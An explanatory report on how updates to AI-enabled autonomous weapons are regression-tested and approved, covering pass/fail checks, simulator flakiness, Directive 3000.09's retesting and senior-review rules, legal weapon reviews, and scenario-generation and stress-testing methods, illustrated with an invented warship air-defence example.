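Updates to language models often introduce new failures, even when average accuracy improves. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer versions of openly available models. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems and one of their six test sets, the older model solved between 43 and 125 of the problems they analysed, depending on the pair. The newer model failed 10 to 17 of those, which was at least 8 per cent in every pair. In another test, an older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the newer model chose the howler monkey.

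Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would predict which answers were likely to get worse. Low confidence in the old model predicted this fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but on HumanEval it was often little better than chance. No signal they tried worked best for every task and every update. They then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three cases they describe in detail, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. A ship that applied its old threshold to doubtful radar tracks would have the same problem, since it would again ignore any drones among them.

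These models answer isolated questions, and the programming tests were small, so the percentages do not carry over to weapons. But there are reasons to expect the same kind of failure in military classifiers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, reports that new failures are most likely when developers add categories, as a navy would if it taught a model that sorts radar tracks to recognise a new type of drone. Developers also can't assume that only the drone scenarios need to be run again. Ordinary regression testing relies on the effects of a change staying close to the changed code, which they do not in autonomous systems, according to the review *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025).

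### How developers write a pass/fail check

All these counts depend on the rule that labels each run a pass or a fail. Developers commonly write such rules in four ways.

A prohibition on states is a rule that a given condition must never occur. On the ship, it might be "the gun never fires at an aircraft that the scenario lists as friendly". The simulator records the true identity of every aircraft, so a computer can apply the rule even when the ship's system misidentifies one. But a run still passes if the drone attack ends after the gun has locked on to a friendly helicopter and before it fires. A stricter rule would forbid the system from assigning a weapon to a friendly aircraft.

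Timing rules set how soon, or in what order, things must happen. For example, the gun must stop firing within one second of the watch officer's order. Some breaches can be detected only by looking at several events together. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for a simulated assistant that plans medical evacuations. One rule allows a launch only if clearance and authority to launch both came within a set period beforehand. The launch command looks the same whether or not the clearance has expired, so the check needs a record of earlier events. On the ship, a permission to fire without approval might lapse after ten minutes, and a shot in the eleventh minute would then be a failure even if it hit a drone.

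Developers can also use the old version as the standard and flag every scenario in which it held fire and the new one fires. This check is easy to write because they don't need to know the right answer in advance. But along with the helicopters, it would flag every slow drone that the navy wanted the new version to shoot down, and it would miss any error that both versions make. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a difference between versions does not by itself show whether safety has suffered.

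They therefore combine the comparison with metamorphic tests, which check a relation that must hold between similar scenarios. Their introductory example is a program that calculates the sine of *x*. Even if nobody knows the correct value, the program should give the same answer for *x* and for *x* + 2π, and if it does not, it has a fault. In general, a metamorphic test has two parts:

if inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in a stated way, then outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in a stated way.

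In the air-defence case, x₁ could be a scenario with a silent helicopter, and x₂ the same scenario with a working transponder. If the system holds fire in x₁, it must also hold fire in x₂, because a friendly reply should never make an attack more likely. A system that broke this rule would clearly be faulty, but a faulty system can also follow it. With the lowered threshold, the system follows the rule and still fires at the silent helicopter, just as a program that always returned zero would pass the sine test.

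Some relations that look safe are also false. If a ship's mast blocks the identification signal on one side, the system may decide differently about a helicopter approaching from the left than about one approaching from the right. A check that requires the same decision in both cases could then fail in a correct simulation, even if the update had changed nothing.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues use a search program to find pairs of scenarios in which one version breaks a relation much more severely than the other. They tried it on Interfuser, a self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator, and it found more distinct, severe differences between versions than simpler searches did. Developers can use such results to identify particular situations that the update has made worse, but the search covers only the relations that somebody thought to write.

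### Behaviour that resists a written rule

Some required behaviour, such as proportionality, is hard to put into any of these forms. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a drone approaches the ship over a crowded fishing harbour, shells that miss it will fall among the boats. Developers could write "fail if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeds two", but the law sets no such limit. An officer might reasonably accept a risk to three people when the drone threatens a ship with 300 aboard, and refuse a risk to one when it threatens an empty barge.

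Sparrow and colleagues include the commander's intent among the things an autonomous system must take into account when it selects an action. Intent is also difficult because it changes. On Monday the warship is escorting a loaded tanker, and the commander wants the tanker protected even at some risk to the warship. By Tuesday the tanker has left, and protecting the warship comes first. Developers can write these priorities into each scenario as a ranked list. But commanders explain their intent partly so that subordinates can act sensibly in unforeseen situations, which a list written in advance leaves out.

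An attacker must spare people who clearly show that they are surrendering and who stop fighting, but aircraft have no universally accepted signal of surrender. A pilot who wants to defect might fly slowly towards the ship with the landing gear down, but an enemy could fake this. In a simulation, the scenario's author decides that the pilot is surrendering and chooses how to show it. The check then tests whether the system recognises the author's signal, which may not be the one a real pilot would use.

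Developers write a pass/fail check in advance, and a computer applies it to the recorded facts of each run. But some required behaviour depends on weighing the facts of a particular case, and competent officers have no agreed formula for doing so. Any formula the developers choose will therefore sometimes pass a run that those officers would condemn, or fail one that they would approve. If so, passing every check can't show that an update has preserved this part of the required behaviour.

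Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking something narrower. Kekatos and colleagues consider a medical aircraft that displays its protective emblem while carrying ammunition across the front line. Whether this is perfidy, the crime of exploiting an enemy's trust in legal protection, depends on intent. Their software cannot establish intent, so it blocks the flight on the observable facts alone. It can also return the verdict "presumably violated" and refer the case to a person, although in their experiments these verdicts came from just a list of keywords. The navy could similarly require the system to prompt the watch officer for a decision before firing whenever civilian boats are within 500 metres. A computer can easily check that this happened, but the officer must still make the hard judgement and may have only a few seconds to do so.

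Another reply is that experts don't need a formula, because they can watch a sample of runs and say which are acceptable. This reasonably answers the claim that such behaviour cannot be tested at all. Military testers already work this way to some extent, and Sparrow and colleagues describe judgements of a system's operational effectiveness as inherently qualitative.

At five minutes a run, the panel would need 833 hours to watch all 10,000 runs of the new version. A random sample of 300 would have about a 22 per cent chance of including none of the 50 new failures. It would be better to have a computer pick out the runs in which the two versions acted differently and show the panel only those.

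Experts are also inconsistent. Yousefizadeh and colleagues note that experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a new situation, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that their verdicts on simulated driving can be subjective or unreliable. In the worked example, the two versions' results differ in only 1.2 per cent of scenarios. An officer who changed his mind about 2 per cent of runs from one week to the next would create more apparent changes than the update did. It would help to have the same officer judge both versions' runs of a scenario together, without knowing which is which.

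Finally, the panel has to meet again for the next version, because that version will act differently. Sparrow and colleagues observe that regression testing never ends. They also say that there is no theory for assessing the quality of decisions in general, rather than in a specific scenario. A panel's approval of 300 runs is therefore good evidence about those runs and ones very like them, but much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar situation.

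### Faults in the test equipment

Even a well-written check can give a wrong verdict if the software that runs and scores the tests is faulty. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in the study's own software. The study tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos. Each pair showed one physically possible event and one impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier, and the model had to pick the possible one. The study ran every pair under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used as context.

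While reading their code, the researchers noticed that the scoring program was averaging in zeros that only filled empty spaces in the data. Correcting this, without changing the model, raised accuracy from 48.3 to 48.5 per cent, so a rule that accepted any version with no loss of accuracy would have accepted both the faulty and the corrected program. Yet the overall result changed for 11 pairs, getting worse for five and better for six. For eight of the 11, it switched from correct under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

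They then deliberately changed the scoring method. This time 214 of the 506 results changed, with 114 worse and 100 better. Accuracy rose to 51.1 per cent, although the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. The accuracy figure left out pairs on which the four settings split two against two, and there were more of these after the change, so the correct pairs were a larger share of a smaller total. The paired test on 114 against 100 gives a z of about 1, which is no real evidence that the average moved in either direction, even though two in five results had changed.

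Huo and colleagues devised their method of comparison after seeing both revisions, which involved only one model and one artificial set of videos. Their results show that a stable average can mask scoring errors, but not how often this happens. The navy should therefore avoid changing the scoring program and the threshold at the same time. If it must change both, it should rescore the old version with the new program before comparing the two versions.

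Timing errors can be just as hard to see. One action may make several facts true at once. Kekatos and colleagues warn that if software records those facts one after another, it will stretch every time limit in the checks without producing an error message.

The simulator can also give different results for the same scenario. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that regression testing relies on repeatable simulation, which several common simulators do not provide. The 2022 paper on self-driving tests found inconsistent results in 1 to 5 per cent of its cases, whereas a study summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially inconsistent. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not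 log how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually creates, so two runs of the same scenario can contain different traffic without the logs showing it.

Such randomness could account for the navy's entire count. If 200 of the 10,000 scenarios passed or failed at random with equal odds, comparing the old version with itself would produce about 50 "new failures" and 50 "repairs". The navy can measure this by running the old version twice before it blames the update. It should still look at each of the 50 recordings, because shooting at a helicopter is a failure even if it happens in only half the repetitions.

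## When a change requires new testing and approval

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and contains the main rules on how much testing an update to them needs and who may approve it. Every change to such a weapon after its initial operational testing needs some new testing. A few changes also need new approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. If the invented warship were American, its lower speed threshold would need new testing but almost certainly not new approval.

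### Testing after every change

The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" verification, validation and testing of any change made to a system after initial operational testing, in which military users try the system under realistic conditions. This is to ensure that critical safety features "have not been degraded". The rule covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department bought them. Testers must also identify any new operating states and "other relevant changes".

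The directive's glossary does not define "critical safety features". On the ship, a tester might list the watch officer's power to stop an engagement and the check for a friendly reply. When the navy lowers the threshold, both still work as before. The update removes only the accidental protection that helicopters had from their low speed. That protection would not be on the list, so the tester could truthfully report that no listed feature had degraded.

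A stricter reading is possible. Another clause requires the armed services to watch for changes that call for more testing, so they can stay confident that a system "will continue to avoid unintended engagements". A tester who took this aim as the purpose of the whole rule would check what the ship fires at as well as whether its safety features still work.

### Operating states on the ship

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A vector here is just a list of values. A state transition matrix is a table showing which states the system can move between. The simplest description of the ship's air defence uses one variable with four values:

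| From | To standby | To searching | To tracking | To firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No | No |
| Searching | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Tracking | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Firing | Yes | No | Yes | – |

Suppose an update saves a second by letting the system go straight from searching to firing. One "No" in the table becomes a "Yes", and under the directive such a change may require new operational testing of the whole system. If an update instead adds a fifth state, such as firing on another ship's radar data, that state needs its own tests.

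Although lowering the threshold from 200 to 40 metres per second puts helicopters at risk, by this description it creates no new state and leaves the matrix unchanged. The system still moves from tracking to firing, but now does so for more objects.

A more detailed description gives a different answer. Suppose the developers record three values: the mode, whether the tracked object is faster or slower than 200 metres per second, and whether it has sent a friendly reply. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The update has created a new operating state, "firing, slow object, no reply", which the old version could never be in. The navy would have to test how the system behaves in that state.

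The directive does not specify how detailed the description should be, and added detail soon makes it unmanageable. With ten bands each for speed, altitude and range, and five radar settings, the same system would have 40,000 states and a matrix of 1.6 billion entries. A computer could produce that matrix, but almost any edit would change some of its entries, so it would no longer help testers pick out the updates that matter. A short list is more useful, but only if the people who write it already suspect that speed is important.

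### Operating states in a neural network

This problem is worse for a neural network. Suppose the navy retrains the network that classifies radar tracks as birds or drones. If the developers define its operating states by its outputs, it has the same two states before and after retraining. They could correctly report no new operating states even if the retrained network classified every bird as a drone.

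Testers could try to describe the patterns of activity inside the network. But even a small network of 1,000 units, each either on or off, has 2^1000 possible patterns, a number with 302 digits. Nobody can list them, let alone fill in a matrix of the transitions between them. The list would not help much anyway, because retraining mainly changes which radar tracks produce which pattern.

The phrase "other relevant changes" lets testers avoid this problem. They can list operating states for the ordinary software around the network, such as its firing modes, and compare how the old and new networks handle the same tracks. This comparison needs no list of the network's internal states, but it covers only the tracks the developers chose to run. The directive does not prescribe this method, though it separately requires testing to show that AI is robust according to its design requirements.

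### When senior officials must approve a change

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

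Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both stages again if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. This happens when its algorithms, intended missions, intended environments, intended targets or the countermeasures expected from an opponent "substantially differ" from what the officials approved.

If officials approved a drone to hunt enemy radars at sea, an update that sends it after radar trucks in towns clearly changes both the targets and the environment. Retraining is harder to classify because it changes the rule a neural network uses to turn inputs into decisions but not the network's structure, and "algorithm" could mean either. If it means the rule, the classification depends on whether retraining changes it "substantially", a word the directive does not define.

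Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions also apply only to engagements against equipment, not people. The ship's air defence belongs to the second group, since it protects a crew, a watch officer can stop it, and its intended targets are missiles and drones. Lowering the threshold puts people in helicopters at risk, but the exemption probably still applies because they are not the intended targets. Commanders may not modify such a system for use outside the exempt purposes without specific approval, so a navy would need that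 approval to use the same software to hunt drones along an enemy coast.

In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review at the request of one of the senior officials. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing after changes, so a service could field an urgent update without the three approvals, but on paper it would still have to check the safety features. Congress addressed these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policy, and titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The section also extends an earlier act on autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

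The senior review is required for modified weapons, so an opponent's new tactic does not trigger it by itself. The tactic can lead to more testing, but only if someone is monitoring the system in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and includes non-weapon tools and some early-stage projects, so it cannot show how common this problem is among weapons already in service.

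### Many small updates

A service might avoid review by making a large change in small steps. Suppose a navy has an approved autonomous weapon with a minimum target speed of 200 metres per second, and lowers that minimum by ten at a time. After 16 updates it is 40. No single step looks substantial, but the weapon now fires at aircraft that the approving officials never considered.

The best reply is that the directive already compares the modified weapon with the version that officials approved, not with last month's version. On the sixteenth update, the relevant difference is therefore between 200 and 40. By the same reasoning, a service could not excuse a large change by saying it made the change slowly.

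This is a good reading of the text, but someone must make the comparison, and the directive sets no schedule for repeating it after each update. The service that owns the weapon submits it for review when review is required. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a case needs review, but only if a service or another part of the department asks. The first judgement therefore falls to people who usually want the update. The original approval may also have been broad. If it covered "airborne threats to the fleet", the service could lower the threshold to 40 and remain within the approval.

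Small changes can also accumulate across the five factors. A weapon might have slightly different algorithms, a slightly longer mission, a somewhat busier sea, one more type of target and a new form of jamming to resist. Each difference could be minor, but nobody has examined the weapon with all of them combined. The directive joins the five factors with "or", so one substantial difference is enough, but it has no rule for adding up several smaller ones.

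The testing rule has a similar weakness. It requires that safety features not have degraded, but it does not specify which earlier version to compare them with. Suppose a navy's tests cannot detect an increase of less than 0.05 percentage points in how often a system fires at friendly aircraft. If the navy compared each version only with the one before it, it could miss twenty updates in a row that each added almost that much. Together they would add nearly one percentage point, or almost one more shot at a friendly aircraft in every hundred encounters.

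Developers could guard against this by keeping the approved version as a fixed reference and comparing every new version with it as well. They would then have to run three versions instead of two, unless they can reuse the reference version's results. The reference will probably fail scenarios with newer drones, since the navy has been updating the system to handle them. The important test is whether a new version fires at friendly aircraft that the approved one would have spared.

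### Reprogramming quickly

The same directive that requires new tests also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of a weapon with AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before approving a weapon for use, the senior officials must verify that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive's requirement for fast reprogramming is partly a safety measure, because a weapon will keep making the same mistake until it is corrected. But the directive sets no matching requirement for the speed of testing. If reprogramming takes two days and the tests take three weeks, the service must either leave a known fault in place for those three weeks or install an untested correction. A better measure would be the time from finding a fault to installing a tested correction. Faster programming could cut that time by at most two days in this example,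 while a faster simulator might cut it by much more.

The Pentagon's newer software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name, 2026), took effect on 8 September. It directs developers to test continuously rather than treat testing as a final gate, and to automate as much testing as is practical so that every code change produces results. Software must have ways to return to an earlier version or otherwise recover. For AI, teams must set measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them during operation.

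The instruction also directs DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to have testers plan early and watch development, and to accept validated automated results and data from operations as evidence if they are realistic enough. This could work well for frequent updates if someone outside the development team decides what counts as realistic. The instruction expressly requires periodic independent government tests of cybersecurity, but it sets no similar schedule for testing how a weapon chooses targets and refers to the department's general rules for operational testing.

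The instruction also tells the department to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level". Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials decide on a substantial change. The two rules are compatible, because a small team can approve routine updates and refer substantial ones to the senior officials. But the team closest to the code, which the instruction encourages to move quickly, will then often be the first to judge whether an update is substantial. Accountability may make the team more careful. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers remain fully accountable for code written with AI and could face consequences if things go badly.

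### A smaller test office

Under the directive, DOT&E decides what tests a new operating state needs and whether a changed transition matrix requires new trials of the whole system. Without DOT&E's direction, the services would still have to test their changes, but they would largely decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said it had been doing redundant work. Operational testing continues because the services have their own test organisations, but fewer people outside the service that wants an update can now examine it.

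Congress may also move some of this authority. A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A specialised command might understand these weapons better than a general test office does, but it would also be under pressure to field the weapons it was testing.

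The Pentagon is planning a similar body, Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Support for the command in the defence bill looked weak in December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

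### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

All these rules come from the January 2023 text of the directive. In NSPM-11, its memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. Nobody outside the department can yet say whether the clauses on testing after changes will become stricter or looser.

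The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable and controllable. It does not mention operating states or substantial changes. It does require agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a contractor could not quietly replace the ship's classifier. But the memorandum does not define "materially", which leaves the same kind of uncertainty as "substantially".

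It also ordered that, by 3 October, there be standard methods for testing national security AI, including systems already in service. Officials were to review the methods and publish them only where appropriate, so those that matter most for updates may remain secret.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against changing policy too fast without considering the consequences. Senator Mike Rounds said any policy could be outdated within six months, in which case even yearly reviews would be too slow. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, was less concerned about the rewrite. He said his team had written the directive to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers do have reason to want them, since they are among the first to suffer when a weapon misfires. But the sailors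 who most want protection from drones may also be the most willing to accept an update before anyone has fully tested it.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and expressly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop", which does not match this text. The difference matters for updates because a person who had to approve every shot would have a chance to stop a bad update from causing harm.

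The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to the same article. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Putting those rules into law would make them harder to remove, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but only Congress can repeal a law.

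The directive currently excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted this proposal, an update to targeting software in a headquarters could require the same tests as an update to a drone.

### Legal review of a modified weapon

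A weapon can pass its safety tests and still be unlawful to use, so the directive requires a legal review when a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This applies even to weapons exempt from senior approval, including defences like the ship's.

Changing even a single number can raise a legal question. A small private aircraft cruises at about 60 metres per second, which was too slow for the ship to fire at under the old threshold. Under the new one, a private aircraft flying towards the ship meets all three conditions for firing, because civilian aircraft do not send the navy's friendly reply. A lawyer would have to ask whether the crew can still distinguish civilian aircraft from military targets, and whether they need new instructions for busy waters. A test with only drones and the navy's own helicopters would not reveal this problem.

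For many other countries, the duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol and carries out reviews under its own policy. Article 36 mentions only a "new" weapon, not modifications, so the American directive is more explicit on this point. But the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews also includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review.

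A workable rule would require a new review when an update changes whom or what the weapon may attack, or how well it can distinguish those targets from other people and objects. The lowered threshold would require one, but a correction to the colour of a warning light would not. If every change to a data file counted as a new weapon, lawyers could not keep up with weekly updates, but if no change did, a state could have a harmless version reviewed and then make it harmful without another review.

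The United Kingdom, which is a party to the protocol, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under its 2022 policy, this can mean supervision in real time or control through limits that people set in advance. If the speed threshold is one of those limits, an update that changes it also changes the human control that made the weapon acceptable.

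International talks have not settled when an update needs a new review. In 2019 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles that repeat the duty in Article 36 and call for risk assessment throughout development and deployment. The principles do not specify how large a change requires a repeat review. Later talks have sought a fuller text by consensus, so a single state can block it. A growing number of states and organisations are calling for regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

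In the United States, pressure to move quickly now extends to the legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or refusal of their requests to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The memo keeps the reviews, and delay carries a real risk when drones are attacking. But if a lawyer held up the ship's update for a week to ask about private aircraft, the delay would presumably be recorded as a risk. Vincent describes no similar record of the risk of approving an update too soon.

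## How large scenario sets are built and used to compare two versions

A test can show that the lowered threshold endangers private aircraft only if the scenario set includes a private aircraft. Developers can write a few dozen scenarios by hand, but to compare two versions in thousands of situations, they have a computer generate most of the scenarios, run both versions and sort the results. No set can contain every situation, so some developers also use programs that search for situations in which the system fails.

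### The comparison step by step

For the invented ship, the procedure has six steps:

1. Describe a situation by parameters, such as the speed, height and bearing of each aircraft, the sea state, the number of drones and whether each transponder works.
2. Draw a value for every parameter, from recorded operations where records exist and from expert judgement where they don't.
3. Run the old and new versions in every scenario, and give both the same random numbers.
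4. Apply the pass/fail checks and sort the scenarios into four groups, according to which versions passed.
5. Examine the new failures, find their causes and decide whether to correct the update.
6. Add the new failures to a permanent set that every later version must also run.

In step 2, developers can't draw each value separately, because some values go together. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, and a model of air traffic has to reproduce such links, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Suppose the ship's helicopter has a silent transponder on 1 flight in 100, and drones attack during 1 flight in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 1 flight in 10,000. But if pilots switch off their transponders whenever drones are near, to avoid revealing their position, the two coincide on 1 flight in 100.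 A navy that drew the values separately would simulate this situation, its most dangerous, a hundred times too rarely.

Records may also be missing altogether. Katz and colleagues say that developers may have too little data for new kinds of aircraft and must rely on experts. A navy facing a drone it first saw last week is in the same position.

The random numbers in step 3 determine whatever the scenario leaves to chance after it starts, such as gusts, radar noise and how quickly the watch officer reacts. A computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the two versions ran with different seeds, the new one might fire at a helicopter only because a gust had turned the helicopter towards the ship. With the same seed, the old version meets the same gust, and the developers can see whether it would have held fire.

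Even with a shared seed, the two versions can face different random conditions. Suppose the new version fires in the tenth second and the simulator draws one extra random number to scatter the shells. If everything in the simulation uses a single sequence, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two versions have different weather from then on. Developers can avoid this by giving the wind, the radar and each aircraft its own sequence, so that the two runs differ only because of what the versions did.

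Testers usually cannot control or repeat conditions in the field, so they cannot use field tests to compare successive versions, according to *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, a page from NREC, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre.

Fifty new failures may have only two or three causes, so the permanent set in step 6 needs only several varied examples of each cause. Results on this set don't show how often the system fails at sea, because developers chose the scenarios for being difficult. Developers may adjust the software until it passes these scenarios, so they also need newly drawn ones for each update. When the navy changes its tactics, some of the stored pass/fail checks become wrong. For example, the ship may now need to fire at a slow object that it was previously required to ignore.

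Much of this work is still manual. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose a system that would use a language model to automate more of it for drones. A developer would state a goal, such as tracking a missing person in a forested canyon in gusty wind. The model would draft the scenario, translate it into commands for a particular simulator and fix the random seeds so runs can be compared. If the drone lost the person near dense trees, the model would suggest scenarios with stronger gusts or a different path, and turn the failure into a regression test. Agrawal and colleagues describe an early design and report no test results. They warn that language models can invent explanations for a failure, so they want developers to review every proposal.

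### Why a set cannot cover every combination

A scenario with 20 parameters and five possible values for each has 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. If each run took a minute, 10,000 computers working in parallel would need about 18,000 years to run them all. They could complete a million runs in 100 minutes, but that would cover only about one combination in a hundred million. Even running every combination would leave gaps, because a parameter such as speed is continuous and a fault might appear only between two of the five chosen speeds.

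Developers can set a more modest target, which is to include every pair of values at least once. Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but these four runs contain every pair:

| Run | Transponder | Sea | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Calm | None |
| 2 | Working | Rough | Three |
| 3 | Dead | Calm | Three |
| 4 | Dead | Rough | None |

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. Each run covers 190 of them, and a standard mathematical construction covers them all in 45 runs.

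This is enough to find any fault that two values always cause together. But the ship might fire on its helicopter only if the transponder is dead, the sea is rough and three drones are attacking. In a calm sea the watch officer would recognise the helicopter on camera, and without drones the officer would have time to check. None of the four runs combines all three conditions, so both versions would pass. The larger example has 142,500 combinations of three values, and 45 runs can cover at most 51,300 of them, or 36 per cent.

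Covering pairs is therefore most useful when developers can do only a limited number of runs, for instance because each run uses a real radar connected to the simulation. If they can do a million runs and draw all five values of each parameter equally often, every pair will appear about 40,000 times, and every combination of values for any six parameters will almost certainly appear too. They lose much of this coverage if they draw values as often as they occur in practice, because dead transponders will then be rare in the set.

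A set built from pairs also does not show how often the system would fail at sea, because it includes common and rare situations about equally often. To estimate that, developers need a separate set in which situations appear at realistic frequencies.

### Searching for failures

Developers can use the result of each run to choose the next scenario instead of drawing scenarios at random. In the ship example, they might score each run by how close the system came to firing at the helicopter. A *genetic algorithm* starts with, say, 50 random scenarios, keeps those in which the system came closest to firing, combines their values to make new scenarios, changes a few values at random and repeats the process. If the system nearly fires in one scenario with a dead transponder and in another with a rough sea, a later scenario may combine the two conditions.

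*Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ground vehicles. One program intercepts messages between parts of the vehicle's software and deletes or alters some of them. A second program labels each run as a success, a software crash, a collision, a stop that lasted too long or a journey that exceeded its time limit. The genetic algorithm looks for severe failures, but it also favours variety in failures and inputs, since otherwise it could keep finding the same fault. The team, from the University of Michigan and the US Army, demonstrated the method with a simple simulator.

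NREC's tool sends abnormal data, such as out-of-range sensor readings, into a system until it behaves unsafely. Neither method needs a person to write each scenario, and NREC's does not need the source code, which a contractor may not want to share.

A search works well only if the score changes noticeably as scenarios get close to a failure. If the ship fires on its helicopter only when the speed is exactly 60.0 metres per second, and behaves normally at 59.9 and 60.1, no near miss will guide the search towards 60, and the search will be no better than guessing.

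### Adaptive stress testing

Searches like these can produce failures that will almost never happen. A helicopter pilot could always fly straight into the ship's line of fire, but reporting that would be of little use. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most likely way the system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and a test of it on software that prevents aircraft from colliding.

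The method treats the search as a series of decisions by a learning program. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a *disturbance*, meaning anything the scenario leaves to chance, such as a gust or a lost reply to an identification signal. The simulator calculates what happens next, and the program receives a numerical reward. Over thousands of runs, it learns which choices bring the most reward. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, defined by the possible states, the choices available in each, the probabilities of what each choice leads to, and the rewards.

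Let *x* be the disturbance at each step, *s* the state of the simulation at the time, and *p*(*x* | *s*) the probability of that disturbance according to the developers' model. The program tries to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

among all runs that end in failure. It gets its reward in two parts:

- at each step before the end, the logarithm of p(x | s)
- at the end, a constant R (often zero) if the system failed, or −d if it did not, where d measures how far the run was from a failure

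Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. The penalty d guides the program towards failures before it has found any.

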